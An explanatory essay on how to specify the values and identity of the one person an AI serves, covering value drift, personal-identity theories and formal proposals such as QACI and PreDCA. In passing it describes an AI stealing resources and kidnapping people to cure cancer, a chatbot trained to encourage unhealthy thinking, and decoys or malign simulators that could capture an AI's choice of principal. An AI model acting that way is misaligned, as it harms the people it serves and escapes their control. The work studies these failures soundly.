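# Specifying the values of an AI that serves one person, and defining who that person is

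## What it takes to say whose values an AI serves

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act on human values and intentions. Much of it concerns systems that serve many people at once. An AI can also work for one individual. It might invest her savings, weigh up her medical treatments and look after her home, possibly for the rest of her life. The *served person* is the individual whose values such an AI should act on.

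The natural instruction to give an AI that serves one person is "do what this person wants". This does not specify which object in the AI's model of the world is "this person", or whether the phrase still covers somebody who has her memories but runs on a computer. It also does not specify how the AI finds out what she wants, or what it should do if she wants something different at 70 from what she wanted at 40. Human assistants can usually ignore these questions because a client has one body, changes slowly and is never duplicated. An AI that works for decades will see its client change a great deal, and if technology ever allows minds to be copied, it will meet duplicates too.

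Mara, a hypothetical 40-year-old woman, is the running example from here on. An AI manages her 1,000 units of money and makes her medical choices. Later it will also control her surroundings. She may change careers, develop dementia, or upload her mind to a computer, and there may one day be copies of her.

### Specifying values and specifying a person

A *value specification* is the statement, data or procedure that determines what the AI should count as good for the person it serves. The term comes from a 2014 research agenda by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of highly capable AI. Taylor et al. (2016) describe value specification as research that makes it easier to turn intended goals into objective functions, which are quantities for the AI to maximize.

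The agenda gives the example of a very capable system that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects to achieve its goal of curing cancer. The people who set the goal meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but that condition was implicit in their shared culture and not stated in the goal. Understanding the condition would not be enough to make the system follow it. Humans know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. Similarly, an AI could know exactly what Mara meant and still pursue something else, unless its makers had built it to care about what she meant.

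MIRI also thought it implausible that anyone could write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. Language models have since reduced that difficulty, because they can follow instructions in ordinary language and infer much of the unstated context. But this only helps when the person has an intention to infer. Mara has probably never decided whether "me" includes an upload, so even a perfect understanding of her intentions wouldn't settle the question.

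An AI that learns from examples can learn the wrong idea of whom it serves, much as it can learn the wrong values. MIRI imagines training data that labels happy humans "good" and needlessly suffering humans "bad". The simplest pattern in such data may be that human-shaped things should look happy, and an AI that learned this pattern might build smiling animatronics. If the examples all showed one woman, Mara, the AI might learn to value things that look like a happy Mara, and a convincing replica would satisfy that value as well as she would.

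This AI has confused two relations that philosophers call *qualitative* and *numerical* identity. Broadview Press' *Personal Identity* explains that two new dimes are qualitatively identical because they share their characteristics, whereas numerical identity means being a single thing, as when two names refer to one man. The difference can determine whether the AI protects Mara. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* asks what reason you would have to prefer continuing to exist over being annihilated and replaced by someone exactly like you. If Mara were replaced this way, an AI whose goal is for someone exactly like her to flourish would register no loss. Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, hold that identity itself has no practical importance and that what matters is a psychological link to the later being. A designer who agrees with Parfit should build that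 view in deliberately, because an AI that has only learned to recognise a likeness does not check for any such link.

Everyday speech can also cause confusion, as relatives may say that Mara with dementia is "a different person". According to the encyclopedia, such remarks presuppose that she still exists and describe a change in what sort of person she is. Whether she has ceased to exist is a separate question, and an AI that took the relatives literally would stop serving a living client.

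### Uploading, value change and value drift

*Uploading* means copying a particular brain in enough detail that a program, called an *upload*, thinks and acts as that brain did. A chatbot trained on Mara's letters would not be an upload, because it imitates her without copying her brain. Nobody has uploaded a human being, but the possibility is a severe test for any definition of a person, because it would separate one body, one set of memories and one uninterrupted life, which have always gone together. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, notes that software versions of people would be easy to back up, modify and reset to earlier memory states, while biological people would probably keep a stronger continuity of identity.

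*Value change* is any lasting change in what a person cares about for its own sake. If Mara drops a medicine because a trial showed that it does nothing, only her beliefs have changed. If she stops caring about income and takes up badly paid work that she loves, her values have changed. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, and review evidence that all four change over a lifetime. Hunger and tiredness change short-term wants within hours, so an AI that treated each such shift as a change of values would constantly be revising its account of what its client values.

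*Value drift* is value change that accumulates without the person having chosen or endorsed it. Mara's career move isn't drift if she thought it over and stands by it. Her values would have drifted if twenty years of comfortable suggestions from her assistant had slowly led her to care only about comfort. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that when preferences change through learning or reflection, an AI can aim at what the person would want if she were better informed. This doesn't help with drift, because the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones, so the AI needs another basis for choosing between them.

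### Four decisions

The designer of Mara's AI therefore has four things to settle.

1. **Which thing in the world is the person?** The answer is an *identifying description*: whatever picks Mara out of everything else in the AI's model of the world.
2. **Which later beings count as the same person?** The answer is a *persistence criterion*.
3. **How does the AI learn her values, and how do its mistakes get corrected?** The sources might be her instructions, her choices, or a procedure such as personal CEV, which works out what one individual would want after specified improvements.
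4. **What happens when her values or her mind change?** The AI might follow the change, resist it, or wait for someone to confirm it.

A specification needs separate definitions for how the AI recognizes the person it serves and for what makes someone that person. The AI can use a fingerprint to identify which woman in the room is Mara. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that having your fingerprints is not what makes a later being you, since you could survive without fingers and somebody else could have matching prints.

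The second decision refers to "beings" so that it still covers Mara if she is in an irreversible vegetative state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* defines a criterion of personal identity as a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for two momentary stages to belong to one continuing person. On many definitions of "person", however, a human being in an irreversible vegetative state isn't one, because they have no mental life. A rule that compares only persons would then not apply to Mara in that state, when somebody must decide about her treatment and her 1,000 units.

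Each answer limits the next. If the identifying description is a living human body with Mara's DNA, no upload can satisfy it, so the designer has decided whether uploads count before considering the question. If the description instead refers to her memories and character, an upload can qualify while the original woman is still alive, and the persistence criterion has to handle two candidates. Depending on the rule, the AI keeps all 1,000 units for the woman or splits them equally between her and the upload. A rule that accepts a successor only when there is exactly one would disqualify both, so the AI would have nobody to keep the units for.

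The persistence criterion then determines what the AI may learn and from whom. Suppose the upload wants to spend 300 units on faster hardware, and the woman wants to keep the same 300 for nursing care. If both are Mara, the AI has one client who disagrees with herself. If only the woman is Mara, the upload's request has no authority, though it may still be a useful hint about what the woman would want in the upload's position.

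What the AI has learned about a person also limits how it can respond when her values change. An AI that keeps one undated ranking of Mara's preferences can't tell a career change from a run of odd choices. Dating the records helps, but it doesn't show why she changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which followed people's moral choices over time, found the mechanisms of change hard to decipher for any one individual because the data did not include the person's reasons for changing. So a designer who wants the AI to treat changes caused by illness differently from changes caused by reflection has to have it collect reasons as well as choices, starting years before the difference matters.

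The persistence criterion can also make the specification circular. If it requires later stages of Mara to share her present values, it implicitly settles the fourth decision. Once her values have changed enough, the AI will treat her as gone and the person living in her house as a stranger.

### Short tasks and lifelong help

These questions are not pressing for much of what assistants do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the examples of groceries, travel planning and mathematics homework, where people mostly know how to trade one thing they value against another, such as quality against cost. Mara's shopping preferences will not change much between placing an order and receiving it. A fixed model of her preferences may still be wrong, but if the system is limited to the task, the damage stays small and she can correct the mistake next time.

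A fixed model of a person's values does harm over decades, even if it was accurate when it was made. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Charlie, an imaginary user of a therapy chatbot. The chatbot's makers learn what Charlie approves of now, then train it to maximise that approval over long conversations. If Charlie currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the training rewards the chatbot for encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them later.

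*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tracked how the preferences of 160 people changed over 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated the same six again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. If Mara had four events like these a year and the rate held, she would go through about 21 shifts of that size in thirty years. This is a rough estimate at best. The ratings covered tastes in food and daily rhythms as well as attitudes to risk and work, some of the changes may reverse, and few of the shifts would be changes in values in the strict sense.

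Current models are poor at noticing such shifts. Li and colleagues generated six-month conversation histories in which a simulated user mentions a life event without stating the new preference it led to. Models then had to choose which of five responses suited the user now. The best of 25 models got 52.8% right. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the benchmark keeps only questions that five models had failed without the history, and accuracy was also low for unchanged preferences. Models did favor outdated answers slightly, choosing the old preference in 29.2% of their errors, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options.

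In a smaller test on 200 of the questions, the researchers gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points, which suggests that the models had the evidence but often failed to infer the change from it. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that even capable models follow preferences less well as conversations lengthen and as users express themselves less directly. An assistant may therefore remember Mara's diagnosis perfectly and still book the holidays she liked before it.

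Even an assistant that keeps learning will lag behind its user's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives a simple mathematical model of this lag. At each step, the AI's estimate of the user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards her present values. If those values move steadily by an amount *v* per step, the gap settles at *v*/λ. With λ at 0.1, the AI stays ten steps of change behind, which hardly matters for a task that is over in one step.

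In the same model the assistant also pulls the user back towards its picture of her, with strength α, while she adapts to changing circumstances at a rate *w*. Her own lag behind those circumstances then becomes

(α + λ) / (λ*w*) × *v*.

At the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05) this comes to 40 steps of change. With no pull from the assistant it would be 20, so the assistant's out-of-date picture doubles the time the person takes to catch up with changes in her life. Tomašev and colleagues used no human data here, and they assumed that the assistant always pulls towards the past. Still, the result shows that errors of this kind need not fade with long use, since the person may adjust to the model instead of the model adjusting to her.

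### One person instead of many

Serving a single person does avoid the well-known problem of merging different people's values. Yampolskiy divides alignment into extracting values from individuals, merging them, and building a system that implements the result. He thinks the merger is probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests, and he proposes giving each person a separate simulated universe so that no merger is necessary. Mara's money manager also avoids the merger, on a smaller scale, because it serves only her.

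Serving one person simplifies the standard formula for merging values, but only while that person's values stay the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi: under certain assumptions, an AI that respects every unanimous preference must maximise a weighted sum, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ, in which each *U* measures how good an outcome is for one person. Much of the dispute is over the weights. For Mara alone, the sum has a single term. But if her values at 70 differ from her values at 40, a designer who wants to respect both has two terms and no agreed weights.

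Carroll and colleagues illustrate the conflict with Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order some. They add that the assistant's own behaviour influences what the later Alice will want, a complication with no close parallel in a vote among strangers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a person is a group of separate selves at different times, because treating her as one ignores the practical unity that makes her a single person. Their objection is a reason not to weigh Mara at 40 and Mara at 70 like two voters, but it leaves open what the AI should do when the two disagree.

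The other decisions still have to be made as well. Yampolskiy assumes that someone will find a way to extract a person's values accurately, so he treats the third decision as already made. He also suggests that emulations could start from snapshots of one person at different ages, each living in its own simulation. If somebody did that with Mara at 40 and Mara at 60, nobody's values would need merging, but the AI would still have to know which of the two it worked for.

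## Picking out one person in the AI's model of the world

The AI that manages Mara's money has many people in its model of the world, and its value specification has to pick out one of them. The specification could identify her by her role or account, her body, a stretch of recorded data, or the computation running in her brain. Today's assistants rely on roles and accounts. Researchers have proposed mathematical descriptions based on data and on computation, mostly for far more capable AIs.

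### Roles and accounts

Deployed assistants serve whoever occupies a certain role in the conversation. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and users as the three kinds of principal, meaning parties whose instructions the model should give weight to. A party's role in the conversation determines which kind it is, so a user can be a human or another AI agent. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules outrank the developer's, the developer's outrank the user's, and text that the model finds in files or on web pages has no authority by default.

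These rules suit a product with millions of customers. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude usually can't verify whom it is talking to, and advises it to consider everyone who might plausibly send a given message. That is a sensible way to answer a stranger's question about drug doses, but it doesn't help an AI that is supposed to spend 1,000 units the way one particular woman would want.

Shared accounts cause trouble even when nobody means harm. Suppose Mara wants 10% of her money in shares, while her husband, who uses the same account, would want 80%. If he writes 30% of the messages and the AI averages over all of them, it will put 31% into shares, which suits neither of them. A thief with her password is worse, because the AI will treat him as the user and give him whatever control over the money the account allows. And if Mara loses her password, her own AI will treat her as a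 stranger.

The AI could ask for a fingerprint before any large payment. This helps, but only because it adds a description of Mara's body to the description of her account.

### Bodies

A designer could describe Mara as the living human with a certain genome, face and set of fingerprints. The thief doesn't fit this description, though an identical twin would share her genome. Recognition systems also have to tolerate small differences, since faces age and fingers get cut. If a scanner wrongly accepted one stranger in a million, about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people could pass as Mara. Such errors matter more for an AI that searches its entire model of the world for something that fits the description than for a scanner at her front door, which few strangers ever try.

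The designer also has to express "living human body" in the terms of the AI's model. A very capable AI might model the world as particles, or as something humans have no word for, and nobody knows how to write a definition of a body that would work in every such model. The main advantage of identifying a person through data is that a file is much easier to define, because it is just a string of bits.

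### The simplest program that fits a person's records

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an early proposal of this kind in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He offered what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what is good instead of a list of good things.

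The designer would record what Mara sees and hears and how she responds, then define "Mara" as the simplest program that turns those inputs into those responses. The designer also defines an imaginary environment in which this program has enormous computing power and can reflect for a very long time. The AI's goal is whatever utility function (a numerical score for each outcome) the program finally writes down.

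Nobody has to run this simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the proposal to defining a number as the count of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition is exact even though no one can calculate the number, and the hope is that the AI could estimate the answer.

The same essay objects that technical choices about the model are choices about values. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, so a modeller might leave it out. But knowing what hunger feels like may be part of why people care about others who suffer. Someone also has to decide how long the program reflects, and few people have useful intuitions about whether 100 years or 1,000 would produce better ethics. I expect the objection to be weaker for a full copy of a brain than for a rough model, but someone would still have to choose the environment and duration.

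Christiano did not consider the definition an adequate solution. He later replaced it with one that refers only to people living in the real world, partly because an AI could be capable enough to gain power and still be unable to reason about such an abstract computation. In the newer version, the AI predicts how Mara would judge her own future, and she can pass the judgement on to a slightly later self, who can pass it on again. Christiano thinks this version also has a gap, because a later Mara might realise that something in her past went badly wrong and keep quiet about it. If she reported it, the AI would choose a different future, in which that later Mara would never exist.

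### How a decoy can outweigh the person

"Simplest" has a technical meaning in these proposals. The complexity of a thing is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it, and a common rule gives each candidate a weight of 2 to the minus length. Suppose the shortest description that leads to Mara takes 500 bits, and a decoy that fits all the same records takes 495. The ratio of their weights is

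2⁻⁴⁹⁵ / 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁵ = 32.

The decoy therefore gets 32/33 of the total weight, or about 97%. If the AI divided Mara's 1,000 units in proportion, the decoy's wishes would govern about 970 of them and hers about 30.

Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, explained how something other than Mara could fit her records better than she does. A description of her has to cover the laws of physics, her place in the universe, and a way of reading her nerve signals as words. Somebody with far more computing power could simulate her whole situation and store the results where a short program can find them. The stored answers would match Mara's up to the present and then change to whatever the simulator wanted. The simulator doesn't have to exist in our universe, because the AI gives some weight to every universe that a program can describe.

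More records help only if the decoy gets something wrong. If a new observation is 64 times as probable under the Mara description as under the decoy, the odds change from 32 to 1 against the Mara description to 2 to 1 in its favour. If the decoy reproduces every record, collecting more doesn't make it less likely. Ordinary modelling mistakes are easier to deal with. Christiano has argued that a slightly wrong model of a brain makes conspicuously bad predictions, so observations should eliminate it quickly.

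The lengths of 495 and 500 bits are invented. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces something, and nobody has shown that the program for a real decoy would be shorter than the one for a real person. Still, the argument shows that this rule gives a person no built-in advantage. A household AI that recognizes Mara by recordings of her voice has a more familiar version of the problem, because a cloned voice could match the recordings as well as hers does.

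### QACI: finding a person through a file

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, avoids modelling Mara from her records. It uses a file to mark a place and time, and relies on whoever was there. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A computer generates a long random file, called the question, and sends it to Mara.
2. Mara opens it, thinks for a day, and sends back a file of her own, called the answer.
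3. Only then does the AI start pursuing its goal.
4. The AI works out what she would have answered if the question file had contained something else, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.
5. It treats that hypothetical answer as a mathematical function and chooses an action that it expects to score well.

The file has to be random so that it won't turn up elsewhere by accident. Two independent strings of 1,000 random bits match with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so any matching file is almost certainly a copy. Mara's hypothetical answer can also serve as the next hypothetical question, which in effect gives her many days to think.

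Leake and Persson, of the alignment group Orthogonal, expressed this mathematically. Their AI considers many hypotheses about how the universe began and how it develops. To find the file in a hypothetical universe, it tries pairs of programs. One program, *f*, splits a state of the world into the file and everything else. The other, *g*, combines a file with everything else to produce a state of the world. A pair qualifies if *f* extracts the actual question file from the world and correctly reads back any other file of the same length that *g* inserts. The AI uses *g* to work out what would have happened with a different question.

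Each way of locating the file then gets a weight, which is roughly

simplicity of (*f*, *g*) × weight of the world-state × average of (shared past / running time).

The average runs over all the files that *g* could insert. "Shared past" measures how much history the altered world has in common with the original, so the AI prefers changes that affect the file and leave Mara's earlier life alone. A pair of programs that takes twice as long to run as an otherwise equal pair gets half the weight. The weighting ignores the length of the description of "everything else", because otherwise a richly detailed world would count against the hypothesis that contains it.

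The simplicity rule that Leake and Persson suggest is harsher than the one in the decoy example because it squares the penalty for length. If running times were equal, a decoy specified in five fewer bits than Mara would be favored over her by 1,024 to 1.

Two further conditions link the files. First, the AI also locates data that its makers collected before the question and data that they collected after it, and the question must come before the later data. Second, a valid answer must begin with a signature, a code that takes a lot of computation to produce from the answer and the hypothetical question. Without the signature, the AI could find almost any string somewhere in the future and mistake it for a reply.

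QACI does not define Mara. If her sister had sat down at the computer that day, the AI would serve her sister. Mara has to remain the same person only for as long as she takes to answer, so the designer avoids most of the difficulty of a persistence criterion. But the AI also relies on what she was like that day, even if she was ill or frightened.

### When QACI finds the wrong file

The programs might by accident find a backup of the question instead of the copy that Mara opened. Changing the backup wouldn't change what she read, so she would still be replying to random noise. The signature should expose this, because the code on her reply would not match the hypothetical question. However, Leake and Persson rescale the answers for each location of the question, so that a location doesn't lose influence when its answer is hard to find. A wrong location with only a few freakish "answers"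 could therefore keep its full share of influence over the AI.

An adversary could also cause errors. Distant aliens, or the AI itself at a later date, could fill much of the universe with copies of the question, each paired with a fake respondent who gives convenient answers. To guard against this, the AI considers, for each pair of programs, only the world-states with the highest weight among those where the pair works. This rule is meant to select the world-states closest in time, so that the AI picks the original over copies an attacker makes later.

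This rule is limited because it applies to each pair of programs separately. A pair that can read only the attacker's format will never find Mara's file, so her file can't displace the copy. Such a pair must still beat other pairs on simplicity and running time, but the decoy example shows why that requirement may not be enough to exclude it. Leake and Persson also have no formal way to stop *f* and *g* from computing the signature themselves, which would let the AI "find" an answer that nobody wrote.

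Leake and Persson believe their formalization fills in most of the critical details, but it is still a definition and not a working system. They describe their method for combining the scores as tentative. Calculating the result exactly would require summing over infinitely many programs, so a real AI would have to estimate it.

### PreDCA: finding the program in a person's brain

Precursor detection, classification and assistance (PreDCA), a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, treats Mara's mind as a program that her brain runs and looks for that program directly. QACI was developed partly because it is hard to predict whether PreDCA would pick out the part of a person's mind whose goals we would want an AI to follow.

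PreDCA depends on infra-Bayesian physicalism. The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with worlds too complicated for the AI to model fully. The AI keeps a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set. If a plan's expected result is 60 units under one distribution and 20 under another, the AI values it at 20. It would prefer a plan with expected results of 40 and 30, which it values at 30. As long as the true distribution is in the set, the AI can expect at least the value it calculated.

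The "physicalism" part changes the viewpoint from which the AI describes the world. Most theoretical models of AI describe everything in terms of what the AI observes. Kosoy explained the drawbacks of this to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Such an AI needs a bridge rule, which translates the particles of physics into the pixels of its camera. If someone throws a towel over the camera, the AI may seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels go black, because this makes its hypothesis only slightly longer. According to Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do. Such an AI also can't reason about events before it existed, so it couldn't identify Mara as the woman who switched it on.

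A physicalist AI describes the universe from outside and searches it for places where its own source code is running. It can also search for other programs. To test whether a program is running, the AI checks whether the world would be different if the program had produced a different output. For example, one program might decide whether Mara accepts a job. If a different output would put her in a different office on Monday, something in the world is running that program, presumably her brain.

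The next step is to decide which programs pursue goals. For a program *P* and a utility function *U*, PreDCA measures how strongly *P* pursues *U* with the formula

*g*(*P* | *U*) = −log₂ Pr[*U*(⌈*P*⌉, π) ≥ *U*(⌈*P*⌉, *P*\*)].

Here ⌈*P*⌉ is the program's place in the world, *P*\* is the policy it actually follows, and π is a policy drawn at random. The formula converts to bits the chance that a random policy would do at least as well as *P*\*. If one in 1,024 random policies would keep Mara's savings at least as safe as her own policy does, she scores 10 bits for that goal.

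PreDCA subtracts a goal's complexity, *K*(*U*), from its score, *g*, because any behaviour is perfect for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. It then gives each goal a probability proportional to 2^(*g* − *K*). Suppose "keep the savings safe" scores 40 bits and takes 25 to describe, while "spend exactly as Mara has spent" scores 200 and takes 210. The net scores are 15 and −10, so the AI considers the first goal 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as likely as the second.

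This correction depends on how the AI draws its random policies. If every sequence of actions is equally likely, the goal "act exactly as this brain would" gains one bit of score with each yes-or-no choice that Mara makes, while its description stays the same length. After enough choices, it would outscore any sensible goal. Drawing simpler policies more often should prevent this, because random draws would then match Mara's own policy often enough to keep exact imitation from scoring too high.

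### Deciding which program is the user

The universe runs many programs that pursue goals, so PreDCA keeps only the precursors, which are those that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. Mara qualifies if she could have left the AI switched off. A cat that could have chewed through the power cable also qualifies, and aliens who could have invaded long ago might too.

The test can miss Mara when the AI's hypothesis already implies that she creates the AI, because supposing that she doesn't would contradict the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests testing slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open whether she does, but thinks the definition may have major conceptual holes.

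To choose among the precursors, the AI picks the one with the fastest two-way connection to itself. Mara sees its output and can reply within seconds, while her sister, who hears about it by telephone, might take ten minutes. The designer can set a maximum response time and count anyone who meets it as a user. If the limit is a few seconds, a nurse in the same room might also count, so Kosoy suggests choosing the agent whose actions and observations are most closely linked to the AI's. The precursor test is still necessary because the AI could otherwise build a new agent, place it closer than Mara, and serve that agent instead.

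Finally, the AI infers a utility function from the program that Mara was running before the AI existed. It therefore gains nothing by changing her afterwards, but it also won't adapt if her values change.

Decoys are also a problem for PreDCA, because the AI may consider hypotheses in which somebody is simulating everything it sees. Kosoy originally planned to discard any hypothesis with a precursor that was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. This requires a reliable way to classify minds, and Kosoy had no concrete plan for building one.

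A critic of the threshold argued that a simulator might place itself inside the threshold and the real user outside it. Kosoy replied that a simulation has to match what the AI observes, or the evidence will refute it. It must therefore reproduce how the AI and the user respond to each other, so it can't loosen the link between them. The critic answered that the AI doesn't know every microscopic detail of the user's brain, so a simulator could slow the signals slightly. Kosoy said a slight delay would still leave the user inside the threshold.

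This deals with slow signals, but it doesn't rule out the simulator. Kosoy acknowledged that an attacker might design a malign simulation so as to count as the user, but was more worried about a simulation so coarse that the simulated user no longer registers as an agent. The AI would then have to recognize "coarse-grained" agents too, and Kosoy thought working out how would probably need more mathematics.

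The critic also doubted that any procedure could remove every attack from so large a space of hypotheses. Kosoy replied that some cryptographic protocols resist every attack within their assumptions, however many are possible. A large number of attacks therefore doesn't make defence impossible, but cryptographers have proofs, while Kosoy was describing a theorem that the theory did not yet have. One candidate theorem would show that an AI and a user who can observe each other closely must come to compatible beliefs, so a decoy could fool the AI only if it would also convince the user. Kosoy noted that the theorem might require the two to have similar goals from the start. In that case, it would assume much of what it was meant to prove.

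Kosoy's overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), renames PreDCA "Physicalist Superimitation" and still calls it a hypothesized protocol. According to a later comment on the overview, the field has more problems ready to work on than competent researchers to solve them. Later work by Kosoy and collaborators includes recorded lectures, performance guarantees for decisions based on sets of probability distributions, and a form of learning in which an AI may give several answers at once. These results strengthen the learning theory beneath the protocol but don't supply the missing classifier for minds.

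## Deciding which later beings are the same person

An identifying description lets the AI find Mara today. To manage her 1,000 units for the rest of her life, it also needs a persistence criterion, which determines who counts as Mara later. Three cases help compare possible criteria. In ordinary ageing, Mara reaches 90 with different tastes and few memories of being 40. In total amnesia, an infection at 55 destroys every memory of her life but spares her character, skills and speech. In severe dementia, Mara at 80 no longer recognises her family or makes plans, and her character has changed, but she still feels pain and comfort.

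### The living organism

On the biological view, also called animalism, Mara is a human animal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), this view holds that someone who is a person now is the same individual as something existing at another time if and only if their biological organisms are continuous. The later individual doesn't have to be a person, so Mara could survive in a permanent vegetative state. She also doesn't have to keep the same cells. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* describes an account on which an organism persists as long as its internal organisation is continuous enough. Animalists disagree about whether Mara would go on existing as a corpse or stop existing when her body stopped functioning.

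The case for animalism starts from the natural thought that Mara was once a foetus and could one day fall into a vegetative state. If so, being a person is a phase she goes through, like being a teenager, and her survival can't depend on the mental capacities that make her a person.

The standard objection to animalism is a thought experiment in which surgeons move Mara's cerebrum, the large upper part of her brain, into another body and keep the old body alive. The recipient has her memories and carries out her plans, and most people judge that the recipient is Mara. Animalism implies that Mara is the unconscious donor. If her AI used animalism to identify her, it would have to spend her money on the donor and treat the recipient as a stranger who mistakenly believes she is Mara.

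### Memory and psychological continuity

John Locke argued in the 1690s that a person extends as far back as her consciousness does. Philosophers usually take this to mean that a later woman is Mara if she remembers Mara's thoughts and experiences. Locke wanted a criterion that fits moral responsibility. He asked how punishing someone for deeds he can't remember would differ from creating him miserable.

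Thomas Reid replied with the case of a brave officer who stole apples as a boy. At 40, the officer captures an enemy standard and still remembers stealing the apples. At 80, as a general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the apples. By Locke's criterion, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. This is a contradiction, because if A is B and B is C, then A must be C. Joseph Butler objected that memory can't be what makes an experience Mara's, because she can only remember experiences that are already hers.

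Later philosophers, including Sydney Shoemaker and Derek Parfit, revised the theory to meet these objections. To answer Butler, they replaced memory with "quasi-memory", which requires only that somebody had the experience and that it caused the memory in the right way. One quasi-memory isn't enough, since someone implanted with your memory of a walk in Antarctica would not become you. The revised theory therefore requires many direct links, which can involve intentions, beliefs, goals and character as well as memories.

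These direct links make up *psychological connectedness*. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. This answers Reid's objection, because the officer links the general to the boy. On Parfit's version of the criterion, a later person is Mara if and only if she is uniquely psychologically continuous with Mara. The uniqueness condition handles cases in which Mara is copied.

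The designer must still choose among psychological theories, which, according to Sauchelli, differ over which mental states count, how they must be connected, and whether they must form a structure such as a life story. Some also require a minimum percentage of the connections that normally hold from one day to the next. Schechtman (2017), in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, mentions minimalist accounts of identity, which require only that bare sentience continue. An AI with a minimalist criterion would serve Mara for as long as she could feel anything.

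### Closest continuers and patterns

Under Robert Nozick's 1981 theory, a later being is Mara if it grew out of her, resembles her closely enough, and is closer to her than any rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Nozick among the philosophers who combine physical and mental continuity. In all three of Mara's cases there is no rival, so the woman in her body only has to meet the first two conditions. The drawback is that her status depends on who else exists, so a woman with dementia could qualify as Mara and then lose that status because a closer successor had appeared elsewhere.

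On another view, a person is a pattern of information made up of memories, values, relationships and traits. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) develops this idea for AI systems and then applies it to humans. A pattern can survive in part, so on this view Mara's survival is a matter of degree. Parts of her pattern can also exist outside her body, for instance in a husband who shares years of private history with her.

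Anticriterialists deny that any informative conditions are both necessary and sufficient for a person to persist. They may be right, but the AI still has to decide whose bills to pay, so its designer needs a working rule.

### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit questioned why we should care about identity at all. Suppose surgeons are about to put Mara's brain into another woman's head, and the resulting person will be in terrible pain unless somebody pays 300 units beforehand. If animalism is true, Mara stays behind with her old body, so an AI that serves only whoever is identical to Mara would keep the 300 units. Yet the person in pain will have Mara's memories, hopes and fears, and Mara would probably want the AI to pay. If she has good reason to want this, something other than identity matters to her.

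The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* set out two of Parfit's theses. The first is that identity may be indeterminate, so that in some cases there is no fact about whether an earlier and a later person are the same. The second is that we should value psychological continuity and connectedness even when they do not coincide with identity. Parfit (1982) compares persons with nations. A nation's survival consists only of continuities of population, territory, culture and politics, and these are partly matters of degree.

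A person can be psychologically continuous with a later self but only weakly connected to it. The University of Kentucky's *PHI 350 Parfit*, a course handout, attributes to Parfit the stronger claim that connectedness is perhaps more important than continuity. If so, Mara at 40 could reasonably care less about herself at 90 than about herself at 41. Parfit (1971), in *On "The Importance of Self-Identity"*, suggests that such indifference may be defensible where the connections are weak, and that we can describe it by talking about successive selves.

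The following table gives what the AI would owe Mara under each approach.

| Approach | Ordinary ageing | Total amnesia | Severe dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living organism | Full service | Full service | Full service, even in a vegetative state |
| Direct memory | Full service only if she remembers being 40 | Nothing | Nothing, once she has forgotten her earlier life |
| Psychological continuity | Full service | Full service if character and goals count for enough | Full service if the decline was gradual, perhaps nothing if it was sudden |
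| Closest continuer | Full service | Full service if she is close enough | Full service if she is close enough |
| Pattern | A somewhat reduced share | A reduced share | A small share |
| Connectedness as what matters | Concern that weakens over the decades | Weakened concern | Little concern |

Under psychological continuity, whether a person survives dementia depends, oddly, on how fast the disease progresses. If a chain holds as long as at least half of Mara's psychological connections survive from each day to the next, a disease that destroys 1% of the remaining connections every day would never break it, although less than 3% would be left after a year. A stroke that destroyed 60% of her connections overnight would break the chain, despite doing less total damage.

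### Step-by-step and fixed-reference tests

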